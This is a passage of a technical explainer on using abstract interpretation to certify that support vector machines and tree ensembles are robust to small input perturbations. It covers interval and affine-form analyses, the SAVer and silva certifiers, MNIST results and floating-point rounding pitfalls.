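# Certifying the robustness of support vector machines and tree ensembles by abstract interpretation

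## What does it mean to certify a classifier by abstract interpretation?

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for approximating what a program does. An analyser built on it runs the program once on a description of a whole set of inputs, such as "this number lies between 4 and 6", instead of once for each input. Each step produces a new description that contains every result the real program could reach. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in Grenoble in the 1970s, and the avionics industry now uses it to check critical software for run-time errors.

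A trained classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers, the features of an input, and returns a label such as "spam" or "the digit 7". A certifier, or verifier, is a second program that tries to prove a property of the classifier for every input in a given set, usually that slightly altering the input cannot change its label. Most work of this kind concerns neural networks. Support vector machines and ensembles of decision trees are also widely used, for example in malware detection, intrusion detection, spam filtering and image classification, all fields where an attacker may want to disguise an input.

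### The inputs an attacker may choose from

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A forest of 100 decision trees correctly classifies one test picture as a 7. When some of its pixels change by a single brightness step, too little for the eye to notice, the forest's output is a tie between 2 and 7.

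Ruling out such pictures by testing would require trying up to 3^784 pictures, or roughly 10^374, because each pixel can go down a step, stay as it is or go up a step. A fully black pixel cannot get darker, so the number of valid pictures can be smaller, but it is still at least 2^784. If the features are real numbers, as with sensor readings, there are infinitely many inputs to try. A search for attacks may find one, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

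The set of altered inputs that the attacker may present in place of an input x is the perturbation region of x, written P(x). It always contains x itself. The usual choice is the L∞ ball of radius ε, in which every feature may move by at most ε, independently of the others:

P(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }

The meaning of the radius ε depends on the scale of the features. One brightness step is ε = 1 if pixels run from 0 to 255, and about 0.004 if they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The L∞ ball is a cube, and it is larger than the Euclidean ball of the same radius. In 784 dimensions, its corners lie at a Euclidean distance of √784 ε = 28ε from the centre.

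A classifier is stable on x if it gives the same prediction throughout P(x), whether or not that prediction is correct. It is robust on x if it is stable and the prediction is correct. Crossing the two properties gives four groups of inputs, and in the paper on silva, their certifier for tree ensembles, Ranzato and Zanella name the share of the test set in each:

- robustness: correct and stable
- fragility: correct but not stable
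- vulnerability: wrong and stable
- breakage: wrong and not stable

Accuracy is then robustness plus fragility, and stability is robustness plus vulnerability. The figures below are theirs and are for random forests on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of one brightness step per pixel.

| Forest | Accuracy % | Stability % | Robustness % | Fragility % | Vulnerability % | Breakage % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
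| 5 trees, depth 5 | 76.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 | 58.1 | 2.2 | 21.7 |
| 5 trees, depth 25 | 91.3 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 25 trees, depth 5 | 85.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 66.4 | 0.5 | 13.9 |
| 25 trees, depth 25 | 96.2 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The last forest classifies 96.2% of the pictures correctly, but for well over half of those, a change too small to see can alter the prediction. Higher accuracy does not necessarily bring a similar gain in robustness. Going from 5 shallow trees to 25 raises accuracy by 9.5 points, of which 8.3 are fragile and only 1.2 robust. Vulnerability is small in all four forests, so stability and robustness are nearly equal here. The difference can matter on a less accurate model, because for a vulnerable picture, a proof of stability guarantees that the model gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the region.

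Papers in this field define "robust" differently. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, call a classifier robust on x if its prediction is constant on the region, so their percentages of "provable robustness" are percentages of provable stability. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) also requires the prediction to be correct.

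### Support vector machines and tree ensembles

In its simplest form a support vector machine separates two classes, −1 and +1, by a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The classifier is

C(x) = sign(w·x − b)

where w is a vector with one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and b is a constant. Many hyperplanes may separate the training data. Training picks the one with the largest margin, that is, the greatest distance to the nearest training points.

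Often no hyperplane does the job well. The remedy is to map the inputs by some function φ into a space with many more dimensions, where a hyperplane may separate them. Training and prediction use φ only inside products φ(x)·φ(y), so it is enough to have a function k with k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), the kernel, and nobody has to compute φ. With two features, for example, (x·y)² equals φ(x)·φ(y) for φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The classifier becomes a weighted sum of comparisons with stored training points:

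C(x) = sign( Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − b )

Here yᵢ is the class of the training point xᵢ, and αᵢ is a weight that training finds. Most weights come out as zero. The points that keep a nonzero weight are the support vectors, and only they enter the sum. Three kernels cover most uses:

- linear: k(x, y) = x·y, which leads back to the hyperplane above
- polynomial of degree d: k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^d
- Gaussian, or radial basis function: k(x, y) = exp(−τ‖x − y‖²) for some τ > 0, which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart

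Each internal node of a decision tree tests the input and sends it to the left or the right. In nearly all practical trees, the test has the form "feature i is at most k". The input ends in a leaf, which stores a label or a score for each label. Because each such test bounds a single feature from above or below, the inputs that reach a leaf fill a box. For example, if the path to a leaf requires x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ > 5, the leaf receives every input that meets both conditions, whatever its other features are.

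Single decision trees tend to be weak predictors, so tree ensembles combine many of them. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random subset of the features, then has the trees vote or averages their scores. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that verification researchers at first ignored single decision trees because they seemed too easy to be interesting. Ensembles are harder to verify because a small region of inputs can reach several leaves in each tree, and the number of possible leaf combinations multiplies across the trees.

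### Why a single label is a proof and "don't know" is not

An abstract domain is a family of descriptions together with a concretization function γ, which maps each description a to the set γ(a) of inputs it represents. In the box domain, also called the interval domain, a description gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature. For example, "x₁ in [4, 6], x₂ in [0, 2]" represents a filled square. The domain can represent an L∞ ball exactly, because the ball is itself a box. It can only enclose a Euclidean ball, and the enclosing box also includes corners that the attacker is not allowed to use.

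Other domains track relations between features. Convex polyhedra can express that x₁ + x₂ stays below 10, which a box cannot, but they require far more computation. Some domains also have a function α that gives the best description of any set, so that α(S) lies below a exactly when S is contained in γ(a). The pair (α, γ) is then a Galois connection. Intervals have one because every bounded nonempty set of numbers has a smallest interval around it. A disc, however, has no smallest polygon around it, since cutting off a corner always gives a smaller one, so polyhedra have no Galois connection. As Ranzato and Zanella point out for support vector machines, the analysis can still be sound, because soundness requires only γ.

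The certifier replaces each operation f of the classifier with an abstract version f♯ that works on descriptions of sets of values. Write γ(a) for the set that a description a stands for. The abstract version is sound if it never loses a result, meaning that f(x) is in γ(f♯(a)) whenever x is in γ(a). It is exact if it also adds no values that f cannot produce from γ(a). Addition of two independent intervals is exact, as in [1, 3] + [2, 5] = [3, 8]. A chain of sound steps is sound, so the designer only has to check each step separately. The steps are additions, products, powers, exponentials and the final comparison for a support vector machine, and splits and sums of scores for a forest.

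Put together, the steps make an abstract classifier C♯, which takes a description and returns a set of labels. Soundness now means that C♯(a) contains every label that C gives to any input in γ(a). Suppose that γ(a) contains the whole perturbation region P(x) and that C♯(a) is a single label ℓ. Then:

1. Every x′ in P(x) is in γ(a), so by soundness the labels of x′ are among those in C♯(a).
2. That set holds only ℓ, and a classifier gives every input at least one label, so C(x′) = ℓ.
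3. The original x is in P(x) too, so C(x) = ℓ = C(x′) for every x′ in P(x), and C is stable on x.

The argument asks nothing of the domain or the model beyond soundness, and it covers infinitely many inputs at once.

The certifier may fail to prove that a classifier is robust even when it is. In an example from Ranzato and Zanella's silva paper, the certifier computes the score ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4] for four labels. The label with scores in [0, 2] can never win, because the label with scores in [4, 6] always beats it, and [5, 7] excludes [1, 4] in the same way. Two labels remain. Each may win for some inputs in the region, or the ranges could be too wide, or the two scores could rise and fall together so that their order never changes. For a two-class model, the corresponding output is a special value, usually written ⊤, that means "don't know".

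A certifier may fail to decide because of how the classifier's formula is written, even when the classifier is stable. Let C(x) = sign(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), x = (3, 1) and ε = 1, so that x₁ ranges over [2, 4] and x₂ over [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic puts the expression in [4, 8] − [0, 2] − 1 = [1, 7]. All these values are positive, so C is stable. The same function can be written as 3x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x₁ as independent, which gives [6, 12] − [2, 4] − [0, 2] − 1 = [−1, 9], and the certifier can no longer decide. With ε = 2, even the first formula gives [−2, 10], but here there is a real attack, because the expression equals −2 at the point (1, 3).

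A low percentage of certified inputs can have three causes. The model may change its prediction inside many of the regions, the certifier may be too coarse to prove stability where it holds, or the assumed attacker may be allowed larger perturbations than in a paper that reports a higher percentage. Ranzato and Zanella write that if a sound certifier succeeds on q% of a test set, the classifier is certainly stable on at least q% of it, but its stability on the rest is unknown. An attack search gives an upper bound, because every input for which it finds a real attack is certainly not stable. The true percentage of stable inputs lies between the two bounds, and the gap between them is the share of inputs that neither method has settled.

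The gap disappears if the certifier is complete, which means that it certifies every stable input, given enough time. Urban and Miné explain that, by Rice's theorem, no program verification tool can be fully automatic, complete and applicable to all programs. Certifiers for classifiers don't need to handle all programs, so the theorem does not rule out a complete one, and silva is complete for ordinary tree ensembles.

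### Life without loops

Many of the techniques in abstract interpretation exist because programs branch and loop. Where two branches of a program meet again, the analyser merges the descriptions it computed for each into one, an operation called a join. If a variable lies in [0, 1] after one branch and in [5, 6] after the other, the interval join is [0, 6], which includes values such as 3 that no run of the program produces.

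Loops are harder to analyse because the number of repetitions may be unknown. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021) recount in *History of Abstract Interpretation* how Radhia Rezig, who later married Patrick Cousot, showed him sketches of an interval analysis in 1974. He doubted that it would terminate on programs with loops. For example, a counter that starts at 1 and grows by 2 in each round yields the intervals [1, 1], [1, 3], [1, 5] and so on without end. Rezig proposed immediately replacing the unstable bound with infinity, so that [1, 1] followed by [1, 3] becomes [1, +∞). This step, called widening, makes the analysis terminate but loses precision. In an example from the Cousots' 1975 report, a variable j starts at 1 and grows by 1 as long as it is at most 10. The program always ends with j = 11, but the analysis with widening shows only that j is at least 11.

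Certifying a trained classifier does not require joins or widening, so Ranzato and Zanella do not require the abstract domain to provide them. The formula of a support vector machine has one term per support vector, and the number of support vectors is fixed when training ends. Code may compute the sum in a loop, but the sum could also be written out in full, and the certifier evaluates its terms in order.

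The branches of a decision tree never rejoin, and each path ends in its own leaf after a limited number of tests. If a box of inputs straddles a test, the certifier can follow both sides and list the leaves it reaches, instead of merging the two halves into one larger box. The only operations silva needs on input descriptions are intersection and a test for emptiness. It still has to summarise the scores of several leaves as a range, but this takes only the minimum and maximum of a finite list of stored numbers.

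Without widening, the analysis can lose precision only in how the domain represents each step and in such summaries. For some combinations of model and domain, every step on the inputs is exact.

### From program analysis to classifiers

Giacobazzi and Ranzato say abstract interpretation began on 23 September 1975, the date of that report, which the Cousots wrote in French for their laboratory in Grenoble. Their paper at the 1977 Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages, submitted as a handwritten manuscript of about 100 pages, made the theory known. Industrial tools followed in the 2000s. Astrée, an analyser for critical C code in aircraft, combines more than 40 abstract domains, and according to Urban and Miné it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

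The use of abstract interpretation in machine learning began with neural networks. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented the first formal verification method for these networks, which approximated the activation functions over intervals and passed the resulting constraints to a logic solver. Their first case study was a network with three hidden neurons. The 2019 support vector machine paper describes their method as interval-based abstract interpretation, while Urban and Miné classify it as solver-based and credit AI², published by Timon Gehr and colleagues in 2018, as the first use of abstract interpretation for neural networks. AI² propagated boxes, zonotopes (sets whose coordinates depend linearly on shared unknowns) or polyhedra through a network layer by layer. It verified networks with up to 18,000 hidden neurons in less than 10 seconds on average, and its successors DeepZ and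 DeepPoly improved on it with domains designed for neural networks.

Certifiers for other models appeared in 2019 and 2020. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, extended an earlier method for random forests to gradient boosting, with safety-critical avionics in mind, and released it as a tool called VoTE. It divides the input space into disjoint boxes and explores the combinations of paths through the trees. Ranzato and Zanella published SAVer, the certifier for support vector machines, in the same year and silva in 2020. They objected that VoTE was limited to boxes, had no formal proof of soundness and completeness, and gave no counterexamples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had not presented VoTE as abstract interpretation, although it fits the pattern, but the 2021 paper on scaling it up describes the method in those terms,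 with abstraction, concretization and conservative transformers. Also in 2020, Stefano Calzavara and colleagues treated the classifier literally as a program. They translated a decision tree and its attacker into a single program without loops, which they gave to an existing kind of analyser.

Certifiers for k-nearest neighbours came next. This method stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k closest. The certifiers from 2023 and 2024 were sound but left many stable inputs undecided. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presented one that is both sound and complete.

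## How does a certifier bound the output of a support vector machine?

A support vector machine for two classes computes a score and returns its sign, with 0 counting as positive. SAVer, the certifier by Ranzato and Zanella, computes a range guaranteed to contain the score of every input in the perturbation region. If all scores in this range have the same sign, the classifier is stable on that region. Otherwise SAVer returns "don't know". With more than two classes, the model combines several two-class classifiers by voting, so SAVer bounds each classifier first and then the vote.

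### Linear classifiers

In an L∞ ball of radius ε, feature j can change the score w·x − b of a linear classifier by at most ε|wⱼ|. All features can push the score in the same direction at once, so it takes exactly the values in

w·x − b ± ε·Σ|wⱼ|

and interval arithmetic returns this same range. For example, let w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (1, 0). The score of x is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and Σ|wⱼ| = 7, so the range is [2 − 7ε, 2 + 7ε]. It stays positive as long as ε is below 2/7, or about 0.286.

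The certifier finds the input with the lowest score by lowering every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raising every feature that has a negative weight by ε. In the example, this input is (1 − ε, ε). For ε = 0.3, it is (0.7, 0.3), whose score is 2.1 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.1, so the label changes. Whenever interval arithmetic cannot prove robustness, then, a real attack exists and the certifier can output it. This makes the certifier complete for linear classifiers with two classes.

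Ranzato and Zanella derive completeness from the fact that every step here is exact, including multiplying an interval by a constant. The argument works for any box-shaped region. If features must stay between 0 and 1, for instance, the first feature of x = (1, 0) can only fall and the second can only rise. The range shrinks to [2 − 7ε, 2], but the certified radius is still 2/7 because the worst input is still allowed. The analysis is not complete for a Euclidean ball. The nearest point with score 0 is at a Euclidean distance of 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4 from x, but an interval analysis has to enclose the ball in a cube, so it proves stability only for radii up to 2/7.

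The completeness proof also requires each feature to occur only once in the formula. Kernel training returns the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) − b, in which every feature occurs once for each support vector. SAVer therefore first rewrites this sum as w·x − b, where wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ, so that each feature occurs once.

Without this step, the certifier may prove stability over a smaller radius. As a made-up example, let (5, 1) be a support vector of class +1 and (2, 5) one of class −1, both with α = 1. Then w = (5, 1) − (2, 5) = (3, −4), as before, and the uncollapsed score is (5x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ + 5x₂) − 1. Around x = (1, 0), interval arithmetic bounds the first bracket by 5 ± 6ε and the second by 2 ± 7ε. Because it treats the brackets as unrelated, it bounds the score by 2 ± 13ε. The certifier can then prove stability only for ε below 2/13, or about 0.154, which is little more than half the radius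 it can prove for the same classifier with the collapsed score.

### Kernels and the dependency problem

With a nonlinear kernel, the sum over support vectors does not simplify in this way. One could multiply out a polynomial kernel of degree 2, but a picture with 784 pixels has 307,720 different products of two pixels, and each pixel would still occur in 784 of them. A Gaussian kernel has no finite expansion of this kind.

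Interval arithmetic can lose precision when an expression repeats a variable, which is called the dependency problem. If x lies in [−c, c], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2c, 2c], although the result is always 0. It puts x·x in [−c², c²], although a square is never negative. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives the example x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5]. Interval arithmetic returns [3, 5]·[5, 7] = [15, 35], while the true range is [21, 25], which is a fifth as wide.

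A smaller perturbation region does not fix this. For x in [3.9, 4.1], interval arithmetic returns [23.01, 25.01], which is still five times as wide as the true range, [23.79, 24.19]. Splitting the region into smaller parts helps, but it soon becomes impractical in many dimensions because halving the range of each of 784 pixels produces 2^784 boxes.

Interval analysis of a support vector machine loses precision only when it adds the terms of the sum, because an input that makes one term large may make another small. The range of each term is exact if the analysis computes squares and higher powers exactly. This is because each feature occurs only once in a term such as (xᵢ·x + c)^d before the power is taken, and in only one square in ‖xᵢ − x‖².

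### Affine forms

Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 to handle the dependency problem, as de Figueiredo and Stolfi recount in *Affine Arithmetic* (2002). It represents an uncertain quantity by an affine form, which is a number plus multiples of shared unknowns:

x₀ + x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + … + xₙeₙ

Each unknown eⱼ lies between −1 and 1. A feature that starts at 5 and may move by up to 1 becomes 5 + e₁, and every quantity computed from this feature uses the same e₁. The difference x − x is then (5 + e₁) − (5 + e₁) = 0. The interval for a form is x₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients.

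Adding two forms or multiplying a form by a constant is exact. Multiplying two forms produces squares and products of unknowns, for which an affine form has no place. In x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], x is 4 + e and the product is

(4 + e)(6 − e) = 24 + 2e − e²

The last term, −e², lies between −1 and 0, so affine arithmetic replaces it with −0.5 + 0.5r, where r is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The result is 23.5 + 2e + 0.5r, which has the range [21, 26]. This is one unit wider than the true range, whereas the interval result was 16 units wider.

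Smaller regions now tighten the bounds much more. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the same steps give [23.79, 24.20], and the true range is [23.79, 24.19]. Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that the error of an affine operation normally shrinks with the square of the size of the input region, so a region ten times smaller gives an error about a hundred times smaller.

### Reduced affine forms

Replacing −e² with 0.5r also loses information, because r depends on e but the analysis treats it from then on as a separate source of uncertainty. Every further product needs its own new unknown, because its approximation error is a different quantity.

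For a support vector machine this would be expensive. A classifier with 10,000 support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2 would add 10,000 unknowns to the 784 that stand for pixels. They would also be useless, because each comes from a single support vector and never meets a second copy of itself that it could cancel against. SAVer therefore uses reduced affine forms, which keep one unknown per feature and collect all approximation errors in a single term:

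a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ + aᵣr, with aᵣ ≥ 0

Urban and Miné describe reduced affine forms as zonotopes restricted to a fixed number of terms, so a form stays the same length however many products the analysis computes.

When the certifier subtracts one form from another, it subtracts the coefficients of each eⱼ but adds the error radii, because r stands for unrelated errors in the two forms, which may not cancel. For example, (5 + e₁ + 2r) − (3 + e₁ + 2r) is 2 + 4r, with the range [−2, 6].

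To multiply two reduced forms with coefficients aⱼ and bⱼ, the certifier proceeds as follows:

1. The product of the constants, a₀b₀, becomes the new constant.
2. The new coefficient of eⱼ is a₀bⱼ + b₀aⱼ.
3. The old errors, scaled by the constants, contribute |a₀|bᵣ + |b₀|aᵣ to the new error radius.
4. What remains is the product of the two varying parts. The certifier finds its minimum and maximum over all values of the unknowns, adds the midpoint to the constant and adds half the width to the error radius.

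Step 4 allows a choice between speed and precision. A crude method multiplies the ranges of the two varying parts, ignoring the unknowns they share. The best possible result for given linear coefficients requires the true minimum and maximum of their product. Every support vector requires at least one multiplication, so a method whose time grows with the square of the number of features would take too long. SAVer uses an algorithm from *A new algorithm for Chebyshev minimum-error multiplication of reduced affine forms* (Skalna and Hladík, 2017), which finds the best bounds in time proportional to the number of features n. Skalna and Hladík also give a simpler version that takes time proportional to n log n and runs faster on small problems.

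Squaring a form needs no such algorithm, because the square of the varying part is smallest when that part is 0, which is always possible, and largest when all the unknowns shift it in the same direction. SAVer computes higher powers by repeated multiplication, so the error in each product carries into the next.

### An example with four support vectors

Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the method on a classifier with two features, four support vectors and the kernel (v·x)². The input is p = (5, 1) and ε = 1, so x₁ ranges over [4, 6] and x₂ over [0, 2]. As affine forms, the features are 5 + e₁ and 1 + e₂. The score is the weighted sum of four squares, plus a constant of about 3.33. The weights below already include the sign of the class. (The paper's written-out formula applies some of the signs twice, but its numerical results agree with this reading.)

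| Support vector v | Weight | v·x | Interval for (v·x)² | Reduced affine form for (v·x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 47 + 8e₁ + 7e₂ | [1024, 3844] | 2321.5 + 752e₁ + 658e₂ + 112.5r |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 46 + 10e₁ − 4e₂ | [1024, 3600] | 2214 + 920e₁ − 368e₂ + 98r |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 41 + 8e₁ + e₂ | [1024, 2500] | 1721.5 + 656e₁ + 82e₂ + 40.5r |
| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 40 + 9e₁ − 5e₂ | [676, 2916] | 1698 + 720e₁ − 400e₂ + 98r |

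All four intervals are exact, but their weighted sum is [−9.23, 12.74], which leaves the label undecided. No input reaches the upper end, because the first square would have to be at its largest, which happens only when x₁ = 6, and the second at its smallest, which happens only when x₁ = 4.

The affine forms keep track of this. The second and fourth support vectors contribute about −3.48e₁ and +3.00e₁ to the score, and most of this cancels. With the weights as listed, the complete form is about

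1.70 − 0.68e₁ + 0.88r

with a coefficient of nearly zero for e₂. The range is about [0.14, 3.25]. It contains only positive scores, so the classifier is stable with label +1. The true range is about [0.89, 2.35], so even the affine result is roughly twice as wide as necessary.

The paper prints a slightly narrower range, [0.20, 3.07], because of a mistake in its example. For the second support vector, step 4 of the multiplication uses the minimum of (10e₁ − 4e₂)². The paper checks only the corners of the region and gets 36, but the minimum is 0, at e₁ = e₂ = 0. As a result, the printed form for this square, 2232 + 920e₁ − 368e₂ + 80r, is at least 2152 at the unaltered input, where the true value is 46² = 2116. The paper's definition of multiplication is correct, and the corrected range still proves stability.

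### Gaussian kernels

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−τ‖xᵢ − x‖²), SAVer first bounds the squared distance and then the exponential.

Let gⱼ be the difference between the support vector and the original input in feature j. After a change of up to ε, the difference is gⱼ − εeⱼ, and its square is gⱼ² − 2εgⱼeⱼ + ε²eⱼ². Since eⱼ² lies between 0 and 1, the squared distance over n features becomes

Σgⱼ² + nε²/2 − 2ε·Σgⱼeⱼ + (nε²/2)r

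The linear part records whether raising each pixel's value moves the input towards the support vector or away from it. The error radius grows with ε² and with the number of features. For 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the radius is 3.92 before multiplication by τ.

For intervals, the exponential is easy. It always rises, so the certifier only has to evaluate it at the two ends. An affine form has to replace the curve with a straight line and a bound on the distance between the two. SAVer uses the Chebyshev approximation, the line whose greatest distance from the curve is as small as possible. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give explicit formulas for it. On an interval [a, b], the line has the same slope as the chord between the two endpoints of the curve:

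p = (exp(b) − exp(a)) / (b − a)

The curve has this slope at the point ln p. The best line lies halfway between the chord and the tangent at that point. For an exponent t between −1 and 0, this gives

exp(t) ≈ 0.632t + 0.961, with an error of at most 0.039

The certifier multiplies the form for t by 0.632, adds 0.961 and adds 0.039 to the error radius.

A straight line fits the exponential badly on a wide interval. For an exponent between −10 and 0, the error bound is about 0.33, and the affine result goes as low as about −0.67, although an exponential is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range here, from about 0.00005 to 1.

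### Why SAVer runs both analyses

Intervals can also give tighter bounds than affine forms when the certifier only squares and adds. Rump and Kashiwagi square a quantity between 1 and 3, for which interval arithmetic finds the exact range [1, 9]. In affine form, the quantity is 2 + e, with e between −1 and 1, and its square is 4 + 4e + e². The crude method lets e² vary from −1 to 1, which gives the range [−1, 9]. Even the best bounds for e², 0 and 1, give [0, 9], which is too wide.

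Ranzato and Zanella compare the two domains on a polynomial with both features in [−1, 1]:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)²

With intervals, the two brackets lie in [−2, 4] and [0, 4]. Both squares lie in [0, 16], so f lies in [0, 16] − [0, 4] = [−4, 16]. This range requires the certifier to square intervals exactly. If it multiplied [−2, 4] by itself as though the two factors were unrelated, it would get [−8, 16], and the final range would be [−12, 16].

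With reduced affine forms, the first square is 5.5 + 4e₁ − 2e₂ + 4.5r, and a quarter of the second is 1.5 + e₁ + e₂ + 0.5r. Their difference is 4 + 3e₁ − 3e₂ + 5r, which has range [−7, 15]. The paper gives [−6, 14] because it subtracts the error radii instead of adding them. That range is unsound because it excludes f(1, −1) = 16 − 1 = 15.

The true range of f is [−2.4, 15]. Intervals give the better lower bound and affine forms the better upper bound. Which one can prove stability depends on the constant in the classifier's score:

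| Score | True range | Intervals | Affine forms | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f + 5 | [2.6, 20] | [1, 21] | [−2, 20] | intervals |
| f − 15.5 | [−17.9, −0.5] | [−19.5, 0.5] | [−22.5, −0.5] | affine forms |
| f + 3 | [0.6, 18] | [−1, 19] | [−4, 18] | neither |

SAVer runs both analyses and intersects the two final ranges. The result is sound because every possible score lies in both ranges. The last row shows that the method is still not complete for nonlinear kernels. The classifier f + 3 is stable, but the intersection is [−1, 18], so SAVer returns "don't know".

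SAVer, as its paper describes it, intersects the ranges from the interval and affine domains only at the end. The affine toolbox that Rump and Kashiwagi describe keeps an interval with every affine form and approximates each nonlinear function only on the intersection of their ranges. For a Gaussian kernel, this could narrow the range of the exponent and so reduce the error of the straight line that approximates the exponential.

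### The cost of the analysis

Let N be the number of support vectors, n the number of features and d the degree of a polynomial kernel. Ranzato and Zanella give these orders of growth for the running time:

| Kernel | Intervals | Reduced affine forms |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | dN | dN·n log n |
| Gaussian | N | N·n log n |

The interval column seems to count only the operations that follow the comparison of the input with a support vector. Each comparison takes n steps, so the time must also grow with N·n. The affine analysis is slower because each intermediate result has n + 2 coefficients instead of two bounds.

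The radius ε does not appear in the table because the certifier evaluates the same formula once for each input, whatever the size of the region, and never splits the region. A larger ε makes the answer less precise but no slower to compute.

### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume real numbers. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, about 16 decimal digits in the common 64-bit format. In this format, 10^16 − 1 is rounded to 10^16. A program that computes the score (10^16 − 1) − 10^16 therefore gets 0 and returns the label +1, although the correct score is −1.

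Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that such errors can invalidate certificates even for linear classifiers. Writing the score as w·x + b, they used the Euclidean radius |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which equals the distance from x to the hyperplane in exact arithmetic. Their attack moves x by the computed radius directly towards the hyperplane and then tries many nearby floating-point inputs. It succeeds if one of these inputs has a different label from x but is no farther from x than the computed radius.

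In one setting, they measured the distance with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can make an attack seem closer than it is. In a stricter setting, they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, so the attacks they counted were certainly inside the certified ball. They trained 45 linear support vector machines on MNIST, one for each pair of digits, and tried 5,000 nearby inputs for each picture. With the ordinary measurement, the attack succeeded at least once on 44 of the 45 models, and on as many as 23.24% of the pictures for one model. With the strict measurement, it succeeded on 11 models and on at most 0.16% of the pictures.

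These experiments are also a hard test because they attack each input at the largest radius its certificate allows. If the user chooses ε in advance, most certified inputs probably have some margin, and rounding matters only for those whose lowest score is extremely close to zero. An attacker may search for these inputs. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Jia and Rinard first obtained false certificates from complete verifiers for neural networks by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary.

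No fixed safety margin subtracted from the certified radius is large enough to solve the problem for every model. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very small weights and feature values in the billions, and the error in its computed radius grew to the order of 1,000 as they added features. They found attacks even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius.

Outward rounding is a reliable remedy. After each operation, the certifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up:

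[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂ rounded down, u₁ + u₂ rounded up]

In the example above, 10^16 − 1 is then enclosed by the interval between the floating-point numbers 10^16 − 2 and 10^16. Subtracting 10^16 gives [−2, 0], which contains the correct score −1, so the certifier returns "don't know" instead of a false proof. When Jin and colleagues used such intervals to compute the radius for randomly generated linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% in both settings, from about 50% with the ordinary measurement and about 5% with the strict one.

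Affine forms need more care, because their coefficients also record how quantities are related. Stolfi and de Figueiredo warn that rounding each coefficient away from zero is not enough. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds e₁/3 up to 0.334e₁. If another quantity is exactly 0.334e₁, their computed difference is 0, although the true difference can be as large as 0.00067. The computer should instead store 0.333e₁ and add an error term of 0.000334. A reduced affine form already has a suitable term, aᵣr. Ranzato and Zanella state that SAVer sets the rounding direction for all its operations in both domains, but they do not explain how it handles the coefficients of affine forms.

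A certifier with outward rounding proves its result for the classifier's formula in real numbers. The program that makes the predictions also rounds, so its score can have a different sign from the exact one. Interval arithmetic also covers the program's basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, if the certifier follows them in the same order and with the same precision. This coverage is not guaranteed if the certifier has collapsed a linear classifier into w while the program still sums over the support vectors, because the two calculations round at different points. Affine forms may also miss some of the program's rounding errors, because they cancel equal terms by the rules of real algebra, which floating-point arithmetic does not always obey.

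Some certifiers account for the rounding in a neural network's own execution, but doing so can lose many certificates. In the experiments of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, the certifier GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of five networks when it ran in single precision. A double-precision analysis that allowed for the networks' rounding still lost most of the certificates on three of them. A support vector machine has no layers through which errors can grow, so it may lose fewer certificates, but Ranzato and Zanella give no figure for SAVer.

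## How many support vector machine predictions can be certified, and what do several classes change?

A model that recognises ten digits has to combine several two-class support vector machines. Even if the certifier analyses each machine perfectly, it may fail to certify a robust prediction when it works out which labels the combination can return.

### One machine per class or one per pair

The one-versus-rest scheme trains one machine per class. The machine for the digit 7, for example, separates sevens from all other digits. The model predicts the class whose machine returns the highest score. Each machine is trained on few examples of its own class and many of the others, and Ranzato and Zanella note that this imbalance can make the scheme work badly.

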